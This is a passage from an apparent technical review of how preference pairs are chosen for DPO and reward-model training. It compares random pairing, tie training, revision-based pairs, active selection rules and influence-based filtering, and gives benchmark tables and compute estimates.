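Labels on the second pair will separate the accuracy weight from the weights on length and bullet points. If annotators again pick the accurate response 88% of the time, the accuracy weight minus the other two must also equal 2. The accuracy weight is then 2, and gradient descent brings the other two to zero. A pair that differed only in accuracy would also separate them, as would a pair that differed only in length and bullet points, if annotators split evenly on that pair.

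A pair can be useful even if its responses also differ in irrelevant ways. If these differences favour the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected response in others, they add noise, so the model needs more labels. If they always favour the chosen response, they can lower the best result the model can reach.

### Correlations across a whole dataset

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, study "spurious" features, which predict labels without affecting quality. They analyse DPO for a policy that has scores linear in its features and stays close to the reference policy. They find that a spurious feature generally keeps some weight, even with unlimited data, if it is more common in chosen responses or tends to accompany a relevant feature.

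However, if labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and depend only on relevant features, the two effects cancel exactly in the formula and the spurious weight is zero. The bias persists when labels depart from that model, for example because annotators favour long answers. In the inflation example, the problem is instead that the features never vary separately, so the labels provide no way to distinguish them.

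*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding ties, which are pairs of equal quality that differ in spurious features and have a randomly chosen winner. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B to recommend one of two hotels. Quality depended on price, distance, star rating and a noise term. Seven other fields, such as the building's age, correlated positively with quality in training and negatively in the test. To make a tie, the researchers copied a winning hotel's profile and replaced those seven fields with another hotel's.

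With 500 ties chosen at random, the model picked the better hotel 74.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 92.1% when the researchers instead chose the 500 ties with the largest implied margins under an earlier DPO model, because those were the ties on which the earlier model relied most on the wrong fields. In a similar test with emojis, choosing ties this way raised accuracy from 59.3% to 68.4%. A filter that requires a gap in quality would discard all of these ties.

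The method requires developers to recognise when two responses are equally good. In the discussion under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a commenter notes that a developer may have only an imperfect measure of quality, and the respondent accepts that ties cannot improve a model beyond that measure.

Deleting pairs may have little effect when a correlation is present across most of a dataset. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that removing up to 60,000 pairs from preference data for Olmo 3 only weakly affected the model's tendency to agree with users, although the same filter reduced other unwanted behaviours. Six other contrastive losses produced at least as much agreement with users as DPO did.

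### DCRM and best-of-N² pairing

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a score for how much of the difference between two responses is useful. DCRM stands for distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

Here r_Δ is the margin according to the reward model ArmoRM. The edit distance e_Δ is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one response into the other, and p_Δ is the absolute difference between the responses' log-probabilities under the reference policy.

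Average margins in their datasets were a few hundredths, while edit distances were several hundred tokens. When margins are this small, DCRM's numerator is about a quarter of the margin, so DCRM is nearly proportional to the margin divided by the distance. For example, a pair with a margin of 0.03 and a total distance of 300 scores higher than a pair with a margin of 0.04 and a total distance of 500.

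The score inherits the reward model's mistakes. If ArmoRM favours bullet points, for example, DCRM counts them as a useful difference.

Best-of-N² pairing calculates DCRM for every pair of N sampled responses and keeps the highest-scoring pair. With two source models, it pairs each response from one with each from the other. Huang and Goyal tested the method on 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with DPO and three small models. In the table, the first figure is for training on the pairs with the widest reward margin, and the second is for training on those with the highest DCRM. AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates and Arena-Hard figures are win rates, both in per cent. MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

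| Trained model | Source of responses | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Itself | 22.4 → 22.4 | 5.55 → 5.67 | 16.7 → 16.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B | 15.5 → 17.4 | 5.40 → 5.48 | 10.4 → 11.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B | 16.2 → 16.8 | 5.48 → 5.48 | 12.0 → 11.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Itself | 22.8 → 24.8 | 5.01 → 5.10 | 18.9 → 20.3 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Mistral-7B | 19.4 → 21.7 | 4.91 → 5.11 | 16.0 → 16.6 |
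| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B | 21.7 → 24.5 | 4.99 → 5.04 | 17.8 → 19.2 |
| Gemma-2B | Itself | 27.0 → 28.1 | 4.97 → 4.93 | 9.6 → 10.5 |
| Gemma-2B | Mistral-7B | 23.0 → 26.7 | 5.02 → 5.03 | 8.4 → 9.6 |
| Gemma-2B | Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B | 24.4 → 26.1 | 4.98 → 5.09 | 7.1 → 9.2 |

Most of the individual gains are small enough to be due to chance, but their direction is consistent. DCRM did better in seven of the nine comparisons on both MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, and its AlpacaEval results averaged 1.8 points higher.

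Across datasets, average DCRM correlated with improvement on AlpacaEval (0.59), Arena-Hard (0.49) and MT-Bench (0.20). The reward margin alone correlated less with improvement on AlpacaEval (0.43).

Huang and Goyal also removed parts of the score when training LLaMA-2-7B on its own responses. Without the reward margin, the method picked the closest pair, and the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 22.4% to 14.8%, still above the original model's 12.6%. Without the edit distance, the win rate rose to 24.0%, but the Arena-Hard result fell from 16.1% to 14.6%. The experiment therefore gives strong support to the margin but not to this measure of distance.

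### Differences that reappear after training

To see which differences a model learns, Huang and Goyal had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between the responses in each of 200 training pairs. It chose mainly from 11 relevant features, such as correctness, and 21 irrelevant ones, such as humour. A difference counted as desired if it was relevant and favoured the chosen response. They then used the same method to compare the model's responses from before and after training.

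Two of the datasets for LLaMA-2-7B contained the same responses from Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B but had different labels. A reward model chose each winner in the first dataset, while Gemma's response always won in the second. The share of desired differences was 39.9% in the first dataset and 36.3% in the second, but after training the shares were 28.7% and 18.8%. The likely reason for the wider gap is that the fixed labels rewarded one model's stylistic habits, as in Curci and colleagues' data.

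The model trained on the fixed labels used more emojis and bold text, which were both more common in Gemma's responses. Its raw AlpacaEval win rate fell from 10.4% to 9.0%, though its length-controlled win rate rose slightly. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 23.3% to 18.6%.

Good chosen responses don't prevent this. In another test, Huang and Goyal trained LLaMA-2-7B to prefer human solutions to math problems over its own. Its accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%, and it began to write repetitive, meaningless calculations. The human solutions contained more digits, and the model had learned to produce digits.

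### Making pairs by revision

A developer can also create a controlled difference by editing a response. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues do this with a method called CLAIR in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024). Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes a response, and GPT-4-turbo makes it clearer, more correct and more engaging while copying everything that needs no correction. The revision is then used as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. In one example, GPT-4-turbo corrected the number of Parisian restaurants in a table from two to three but kept the outline of the answer.

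The researchers compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs from the same 32,000 prompts. They also introduced a loss called APO-zero, which separately raises the implied reward of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The table shows the largest gain, in percentage points, on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers.

| Chosen and rejected responses | DPO | APO-zero | Best of five training methods |
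|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision over Llama's original (CLAIR) | 0.55 | 7.65 | 7.65 |
| Two Llama responses, ranked by GPT-4-turbo | 4.00 | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| Two responses from other models, ranked by a judge | 1.10 | 0.80 | 2.70 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer over Llama's | −5.00 | −1.70 | 2.45 |

The first and last rows give the best evidence for using pairs with controlled differences. GPT-4-turbo supplied the chosen response in both, but having it revise Llama's answer worked much better than having it write a new one.

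The advantage over ordinary pairs is less certain. Random pairing with an AI judge (the second row) beat CLAIR under DPO. On a later version of the benchmark, CLAIR's lead with APO-zero was smaller, at 5.95 against 5.35. On AlpacaEval, ordinary pairs did better, with a best gain of 7.63 points against 5.08 for CLAIR. The MixEval-Hard figures also overstate every method's performance, because each is the highest of 18 checkpoints on that same benchmark.

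CLAIR's revisions were not very small. They differed from the originals by 1,108 characters on average, only 12% less than two independent Llama responses differed from each other. DPO on CLAIR pairs lengthened the model's answers by 966 characters, compared with 341 for ordinary pairs, which suggests that the revisions introduced their own length difference. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note that a developer could tell the reviser not to add length.

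In *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) start with labeled pairs. In their "bridging phase", GPT-4 edits the rejected response, using the chosen one as a guide, and the edited version replaces the chosen response. With the ordinary DPO loss, these pairs raised average accuracy from 61.3% to 63.4% on four question-answering benchmarks and from 48.3% to 49.1% on four math benchmarks.

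On AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate rose from 16.0% to 20.6%, but its raw win rate fell slightly, from 14.8% to 14.4%. Its answers were about a quarter shorter. Revision seems to have taught the model to be concise more than to write answers the judge prefers.

Jiang and colleagues also tested pairs in which the two responses shared wording but neither was a targeted improvement of the other. They had the model continue the opening of a chosen response and used the result as the rejected one. Training on these pairs gave a length-controlled win rate of 15.2%, slightly worse than training on the original pairs, so shared wording is not enough.

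CH-Wang and colleagues let people decide what to change. Annotators marked the spans they liked or disliked in a response and ticked reasons. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then revised its own response one disliked span at a time, and each revision became the chosen response in a pair with the version before it. Comparing two responses and marking both took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than comparing them without marking, and yielded about nine extra pairs.

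The table gives the trained models' Elo ratings. A model with a 169-point lead is expected to win about 73% of the time.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary responses, ranked by a person | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Successive edits, sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
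| Successive edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

Revised pairs did better than ordinary ones. Full rewrites, which changed everything the annotator disliked, did about as well as successive edits, which changed one thing at a time, and much better than the first edits alone. The relevance of the differences seems to matter more than their number.

The human ratings come from only 263 comparisons over 40 prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the 169-point lead is 4 to 247. The models trained on revised pairs also first received supervised training on the full rewrites, although that training alone brought no improvement.

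### Similar in wording, embeddings or quality

Revision appears to produce exactly the similar pairs that other researchers discard. But researchers have measured different kinds of similarity.

| Similarity in | Measures | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Edit distance in DCRM and the bridging phase; edit distance and shared words in CLAIR | Prefer similar responses if one is clearly better |
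| The model's embeddings | Cosine similarity in REAL; inner products in CHES | Avoid very similar responses |
| Quality | Reward margins in BeeS and DCRM; judge scores in LLM-jp-4 | Avoid responses of similar quality |

Advocates of controlled differences want pairs whose responses are worded similarly but differ in quality. People worried about noisy labels want to discard pairs whose responses are close in quality, regardless of wording, so the two views are compatible.

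Pairs with similar edit distances can differ in their value for training. Jiang and colleagues divided the original UltraFeedback pairs into six groups by edit distance, revised the pairs in each group, and trained separate models on the original and revised versions. Training on the closest group of original pairs, with an average distance of 0.57 on their scale, gave a win rate of 7.7%. Training on a group of revised pairs with an average distance of 0.56 gave 12.5%. Edit distance cannot explain the gap, though GPT-4 may simply have improved the chosen responses.

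Revision also keeps annotators from having to guess between close responses, since the label comes from the edit. The label is wrong, however, if the edit makes the response worse. CH-Wang and colleagues warn that intermediate versions may be inconsistent in style or purpose. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds that an edit to one relevant feature can accidentally change spurious ones, and uses ties to correct for this.

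The conflict over embeddings is harder to resolve. A lightly edited response may have almost the same embeddings as the original, and DPO can then lower the probability of both. CH-Wang and colleagues found that DPO on successive edits could make a model degenerate catastrophically, so they used a related loss, APO-down. CLAIR's pairs beat ordinary pairs only with APO-zero, but the revised pairs of Jiang and colleagues worked with plain DPO. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict likelihood displacement, so it does not predict whether plain DPO will work on such pairs.

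## Tests of pair selection against random pairing

Random pairing needs no scores, edits or ensemble of reward models, so any other rule has to beat it by enough to justify the extra work. Sceptics argue that few rules do, because a capable language model already writes varied and mostly sensible responses, and two drawn at random usually give it something to learn from.

### Online DPO with one selection rule

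*Random Is Hard to Beat* tests this view in online DPO, where the policy writes new responses throughout training and a judge labels them as they arrive. The researchers compared random pairing with an active learning rule that works in two steps. The rule first picks the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated from M sampled responses:

$$H(x)\approx-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\pi(y_m\mid x)$$

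A high value means the policy spreads its probability over many responses. From the responses to those prompts, the rule then picks the pairs whose rewards, as implied by the policy, differ most. Both methods had the same labelling budget.

The researchers trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They used 10,000 examples from each of three sources: the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of Anthropic-HH, and UltraFeedback. The judges ranged from a weak reward model built on DeBERTa, a small older language model, to OpenAI's GPT-5. Win rates compare each trained model with its starting point and are averages over three runs.

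Random pairing had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. Many of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs, but random pairing won all six comparisons judged by GPT-5 models. The table gives those win rates in per cent.

| Task | Judge | Trained model | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5 | 78.5 |
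| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5 | 65.1 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4 | 49.1 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1 | 51.6 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 | 49.0 |

On UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B performed about the same after training on the selected pairs as it did before, so selection removed most of the benefit of training in that test.

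### Collapses in capability

The researchers also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, because a policy can degrade badly and still have a high win rate. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, a reward model for safety, the policy's responses shrank from an average of 206 characters until, by step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty. The win rate at that point was above 70%.

Selection seemed most useful for preventing such collapses. Training Gemma-2B for harmlessness on random pairs lowered its benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 points with Beaver as judge and 12.4 points with DeBERTa. With selected pairs, accuracy barely changed. The researchers suggest that selection may reduce variation between runs when training is fragile.

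Their full results support this only modestly. Average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six of the 27 combinations with random pairs and in three with selected pairs. One of those three was Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback with the DeBERTa judge, where random pairing caused no damage. A single failed run can lower the average this much. The 9.6-point fall had a standard deviation of 15.9 points, about what we would see if one run lost 28 points and the other two hardly changed. The difference between six combinations and three could therefore be luck.

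### What the sceptical result covers

The researchers offer two explanations for why random pairing works well. First, responses sampled from the current policy already suit its stage of training, so most pairs are useful. Second, preference training mainly changes the style of a capable model, and a broad random sample may be enough for that.

They acknowledge that they tested only one selection rule, on two datasets and on models of at most 7 billion parameters. The choice of rule matters a great deal because, although they call it uncertainty-based, only its first step selects for uncertainty. The second step picks pairs on which the policy is most confident of the winner, the opposite of the 50% rule. Yang and colleagues had already found that such pairs gave worse results than random ones, and Lin and colleagues had found the same on one of their models.

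The first step also has a weakness, because its entropy formula sums log-probabilities over every token and so tends to favour prompts that call for long answers, regardless of how unsure the policy is about what to write. The experiment is good evidence against this particular rule, but not against selection in general.

### Nine rules on the same prompts

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each of the roughly 60,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, they collected one response from each of 30 open models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, which gave 435 possible pairs. They then used each of nine rules to choose one pair per prompt.

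Four of the rules do not adapt to earlier labels:

- **Random** draws two of the 30 responses at random.
- **MaxMin** is best-versus-worst pairing, using a judge's scores for all 30 responses.
- **UltraFeedback** draws four responses, has a judge score them, and pairs the best with one of the other three at random.
- **DeltaQwen** always prefers the response of Qwen3 32B to that of Qwen3 0.6B, without a judge. It comes from the delta learning hypothesis, that a clear difference matters more than a good chosen response.

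The other five use an ensemble of small reward networks, which retrains after every 64 prompts. For each response, the ensemble gives an average reward and a plausible range around it, which is wider when its members disagree. The highest and lowest plausible chances that one response beats another are

$$\overline p(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(\overline r(y_1)-\underline r(y_2)\big),\qquad \underline p(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(\underline r(y_1)-\overline r(y_2)\big)$$

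where r̄ and r̲ are the top and bottom of a response's range.

Suppose there are four responses. A has a range of 2.7 to 3.3, B of 2.5 to 3.1, C of −2 to 2, and D of −1.7 to −1.3. A and B are both good, D is bad, and the ensemble's estimate of C is very uncertain. The table shows which pair each rule would select for the judge.

| Rule | How it chooses | Pair in the example |
|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | Widest gap between the highest and lowest plausible chance of winning | C and D |
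| DTS (double Thompson sampling) | Draws a random reward from each range and takes the top response, then repeats for the second | A and B |
| MaxMinLCB | Response with the best worst-case chance against any rival, paired with its most dangerous rival | A and B |
| DRTS (double reverse Thompson sampling) | Draws random rewards as DTS does, but takes the top response in one draw and the bottom response in the other | A or B, usually with D |
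| DeltaUCB | Highest plausible chance that one response beats the other | A and C |

The first three rules come from earlier work on choosing between options by comparing them, and Melikidze and colleagues introduced the last two. The judge, Qwen3-235B, rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the response with the higher average became the chosen one.

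The researchers trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each finished dataset, both as a policy with DPO and as a separate reward model. They tested the policies on GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (instruction following), TruthfulQA (truthfulness) and AlpacaEval 2, and the reward models on RewardBench 2. The table gives gains over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The three-benchmark column leaves out AlpacaEval 2.

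| Rule | DPO, all four benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 | Other three benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.077 | +0.036 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | +0.036 | +0.072 | +0.025 | +0.287 |
| MaxMin | +0.111 | +0.289 | +0.052 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.316 | +0.077 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.020 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | +0.023 | +0.037 | +0.019 | +0.224 |
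| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 | +0.027 | +0.013 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.259 | +0.083 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.281 | +0.067 | +0.339 |

After DPO, random pairing beat four of the eight other rules, including all three established active ones. The four rules that did better all produce pairs with a wide gap in quality between the two responses. The same four also led on three other prompt sets, each with up to 272,000 prompts.

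### Why looking for the best response gives poor pairs

DTS and MaxMinLCB suit a system that has to perform well while it learns. If a company shows customers two responses and asks which they prefer, every bad response makes the service worse for a customer, so a good rule for that purpose soon shows only the strongest candidates. In the example, both rules pair A with B and will keep doing so as long as C and D look worse.

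The judge's scores show this happening in the real data.

| Rule | Average score, chosen | Average score, rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.96 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | 3.32 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 1.63 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.51 |
| DTS | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.27 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.18 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 2.78 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 2.59 |

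DTS found better chosen responses than DRTS, but paired them with rejected responses that were almost as good. DeltaQwen's chosen responses scored about the same as those from random pairing, yet DPO gained three times as much from DeltaQwen's pairs. Both comparisons suggest that a clear difference between the two responses matters more than a very good chosen response, at least once chosen responses are fairly good. However, DRTS and DeltaQwen both produced better policies than MaxMin on these prompts, even though MaxMin's pairs had the widest gap.

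InfoMax failed for another reason. Large, recent models consistently score well, so the ensemble has little uncertainty about them, whereas small, older models score erratically. InfoMax therefore mostly selected responses from weak models, and its chosen responses were worse than those of any other rule.

A scoring rule that is good at picking the best single response can still build poor pairs. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) tuned a rule to pick the best response and then built 4,000 DPO pairs from its ranking. The model trained on these pairs scored 0.571 on a measure called Answer@16. The same starting model scored 0.758 when trained on 4,000 pairs ranked by a different rule. The researchers had predicted that the two scores would be within 0.04 of each other.

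### How large the gains really are

AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, accounts for 57% of DRTS's lead over random pairing in the four-benchmark average, 68% of DeltaUCB's and 66% of DeltaQwen's. Most of the rest comes from TruthfulQA. On mathematics, DRTS led random pairing by only 0.031 and DeltaUCB by 0.016. On instruction following, DRTS led by only 0.022 and DeltaUCB trailed by 0.003.

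The main results for the two new rules also seem to come from lucky runs. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average DPO gain was 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, both still more than twice the gain from random pairing. But the gains on RewardBench 2 fell to 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 for random pairing and below the 0.298 average of five runs on the original UltraFeedback pairs. The researchers had tuned the ensemble's settings for each active rule, which may have inflated the main results relative to random pairing, which has no such settings.

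All the labels came from an AI judge, which agreed with people on 62.7% of comparisons in a separate test. Its scores do not vary at random as human labels do, so wide gaps could be more valuable with human labels than they were here. Human labels could also weaken any rule that relies on predicting annotators' choices. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which covers control tasks, not language models, none of the active methods outperformed its random version when several people supplied the labels. The researchers think the annotators may have had conflicting preferences, which the reward models could not represent.

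### Different pairs for DPO and reward models

DeltaQwen was the best rule for DPO but the worst for training reward models on all four sets of prompts. It gained 0.137 with DPO but only 0.100 on RewardBench 2, far below random pairing. InfoMax did worse than random pairing in DPO on every set, but gave a slightly better reward model on three of the four.

Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to diversity. A reward model has to rank many kinds of responses, but DeltaQwen only compares the same two models. A reward model can fit those labels by learning to recognise the style of Qwen3 32B, which helps little when it has to compare two responses from other models. A DPO policy does not have to rank other models' responses, so it can improve by moving towards the better of the two styles without learning exactly why that style is better.

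The difference may also explain why InfoMax failed here when a similar rule worked well in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Asghari and colleagues used their labels to train a reward model, which then ranked other pairs for the policy to learn from. Melikidze and colleagues trained the policy directly on the selected pairs. A label on two erratic responses can teach a reward model about quality without giving a policy a good example to follow.

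Qi and colleagues also found that their selected pairs had a larger advantage in DPO than in reward modelling. They suggest this is because their rule measures difficulty with DPO's own implied rewards. A developer should therefore choose the training method before the pairs.

### Faster learning or a better final model

With DPO, selecting pairs seems to produce better policies as well as save labels. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed those trained on 60,000 random pairs, which is the basis for the claim that the method needs as little as a sixth of the labels. Policies trained on selected pairs were still better when both methods had used all 60,000 prompts.

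More random pairs would probably not have closed the gap. On a separate set of 272,000 prompts, random pairing gained 0.052, only slightly more than the 0.046 it gained on UltraFeedback. The comparison is rough because the prompts were different, but it suggests that DPO on random pairs from this pool levels off early.

The results differ with other losses. The researchers repeated the comparison with IPO, which optimises the win rate against a fixed policy, and SimPO, which uses a response's average log-probability per token and no reference policy. The table gives the average gain over the same four benchmarks.

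| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| UltraFeedback | +0.036 | +0.135 | +0.181 |
| MaxMin | +0.111 | +0.151 | +0.148 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.098 | +0.145 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
| DTS | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 | +0.007 | +0.007 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |

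Random pairing with SimPO beat every selection rule with DPO. Under SimPO, DRTS led random pairing by only 0.015, which is within the typical variation between training runs. Under IPO the lead was 0.035, nearly all of it from IFEval, where the model trained on random pairs got worse. Random pairing needed a large dataset to do this well with either loss, while DRTS and DeltaUCB came close to their best results with far fewer pairs. With SimPO, selection mostly allowed training to reach a similar result with fewer pairs.

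AlpacaEval 2 also distorts this comparison. Random pairing with SimPO gained 0.496 on that benchmark but an average of 0.057 on the other three, compared with 0.083 for DRTS with DPO. A developer who cares more about those three still has reason to prefer DRTS with DPO.

The reduction in labels was smaller for reward models, even in the main runs. The active rules needed about 40,000 pairs, roughly two-thirds of the labels, to match the full original dataset.

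### Why the two comparisons disagree

The two papers reach opposite conclusions about selection, but they partly agree. Neither found that selecting pairs for uncertainty improves DPO, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* found that most of the rules it took from earlier work were no better than random pairing. They disagree about rules that select pairs with wide gaps.

The rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* and DeltaUCB both favour large margins, but they estimate those margins with different models. The rule uses the implied rewards of the policy being trained. Yang and colleagues found that these rewards can be poor measures of quality, and at the very start of online training they are uninformative because every implied margin is zero. DeltaUCB's ensemble uses the internal representations of Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong reward model already trained on other preference data. The resulting pairs did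 have wide gaps according to the judge. DeltaUCB's saving in labels therefore depends partly on the labels used to train Skywork-Reward-V2.

The available responses were also very different. Melikidze and colleagues could pair a response from a 671-billion-parameter model with one from a model a thousandth of its size. When they limited DRTS to the 15 largest models, its average gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017, below the gain from random pairing over the full pool. The average gain was 0.073 with the 15 smallest models and 0.090 with a mixture of the five largest and five smallest. DRTS needs some bad responses to choose from, and repeated samples from one policy may not include enough of them.

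Selection can still help when the pool of responses is narrow. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, best-versus-worst pairing clearly beat random pairing even though one model wrote all the responses. A reward model scored them, which again suggests that the quality of the scores matters more than the breadth of the pool.

Online training may also reduce the benefit of selection. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, the policy kept writing new responses, so even random pairs reflected its current mistakes, whereas in *ActiveUltraFeedback* the policy trained once on a fixed dataset of other models' responses. Testing the nine rules in online DPO on a single policy's responses would show how much each of these differences matters, but nobody has done this yet.

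### What selection costs

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, one cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with selection and 9 seconds with random pairing, or about 20 times as long. Generating and scoring candidates took most of the extra time. This is hard to justify with a cheap AI judge, especially when the selected pairs are no better than random ones. With human annotators the extra time would hardly matter, because they can take longer than that to compare a single pair carefully.

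The compute needed for *ActiveUltraFeedback* can be estimated in the same way. Generating all 30 responses to every prompt took about 600 GPU-hours, judging them took another 600, and running active selection took 32. *ActiveUltraFeedback* judged every response in advance to compare many rules, but in normal use most rules would need only two judgements per prompt. If compute is proportional to the number of responses, the totals for 60,000 prompts are roughly as follows.

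| Rule | Generating responses | Judging | Selecting | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| DRTS or DeltaUCB | 600 | 40 | 32 | 672 |
| MaxMin | 600 | 600 | 0 | 1,200 |

Using DRTS on 10,000 prompts would take about 112 GPU-hours, more than random pairing would take on all 60,000. Selection saves no computation here, although it gives a better DPO policy. If people supplied the labels at about 419 seconds each, the pace of CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators, collecting 50,000 fewer labels would save them about 5,800 hours. The official summary of *ActiveUltraFeedback* presents the method as a way to cut costs when feedback is the main bottleneck.

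Developers can reduce the computation needed to generate candidates. The mixture of five large and five small models kept about 80% of DRTS's gain with a third of the responses. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated responses for only a small subset of prompts, which cut the total computation for their own selection method by a factor of three. They report no loss in the quality of the trained models.

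Of the nine rules, DeltaQwen needs the fewest resources because it uses only two responses per prompt and no labels. It also gave the highest average gain with DPO. For a developer who plans to use only DPO on common kinds of task, an active rule has to beat DeltaQwen as well as random pairing, and neither DRTS nor DeltaUCB did so on these benchmarks.

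## What filtering can remove that was worth keeping

A filter can raise a model's benchmark scores and still discard useful pairs. Some of those pairs would have helped a different model, and others record real disagreement between people. Deleting pairs can also change which response the learned reward ranks first.

### Which pairs help depends on the model

The most direct way to value a pair is to train a model with it and without it, then compare the results, but that would take a separate training run for every pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, used an approximation called the influence function:

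$$\text{influence}(d)=\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(d)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ(d) is the DPO loss on pair d, and L_val is the average loss on a separate validation set. A small training step on the pair lowers the validation loss if the influence is positive and raises it if the influence is negative.

In one experiment, researchers trained two small models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and used 3,000 more for validation. After each of five passes over the data, they split the training pairs into three equal groups by influence and continued training on each group separately. They then tested the models on 300 pairs. Training on the low-influence group made the models worse. Training on the high-influence group lowered the test loss at first and then raised it, as the models widened the margins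 on some pairs at the expense of others. Only the middle group improved the models steadily.

This is surprising, because the highest-influence pairs should help most by definition. The researchers' explanation is that validation labels are partly subjective, so the pairs that match them best may teach the model the quirks of that validation set. Another possibility is that training on high-influence pairs alone is largely redundant, because their gradients all point in a similar direction. The researchers' "truncated influence function" keeps only pairs in the middle of the influence range.

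Calculating influence for 5,000 pairs took almost ten hours with the 1-billion-parameter model, so they also tested two faster scores. One is the difference between a pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a copy trained on the validation set. The other is the margin the current model implies between the pair's two responses. Selecting the pairs that fell in the middle of the range on both scores took about five minutes.

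The table shows the percentage of AlpacaEval comparisons each model won against its starting point after DPO on UltraFeedback. For a given model, every filter kept the same share of the data, between 52% and 64% depending on the model.

| Model | All pairs | Random subset | GPT-4 filter | Reward-model filter | Two cheap scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.4 | 75.9 | 81.1 | 83.8 | 87.1 |
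| Qwen3-8B-Base | 63.9 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 69.4 | 71.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 67.1 | 64.0 | 67.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66.2 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 76.4 |
| Pythia-410M | 73.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 80.6 | 85.2 |

The scores that take little compute did best with all five models, and the pairs they selected overlapped more within the Pythia family than between families. The GPT-4 filter does not depend on which model will train on the data. On Vicuna-Bench, a small benchmark, filtering with GPT-4 raised Llama's win rate from 73.8% to 80.3% but lowered Qwen's from 62.1% to 52.2%.

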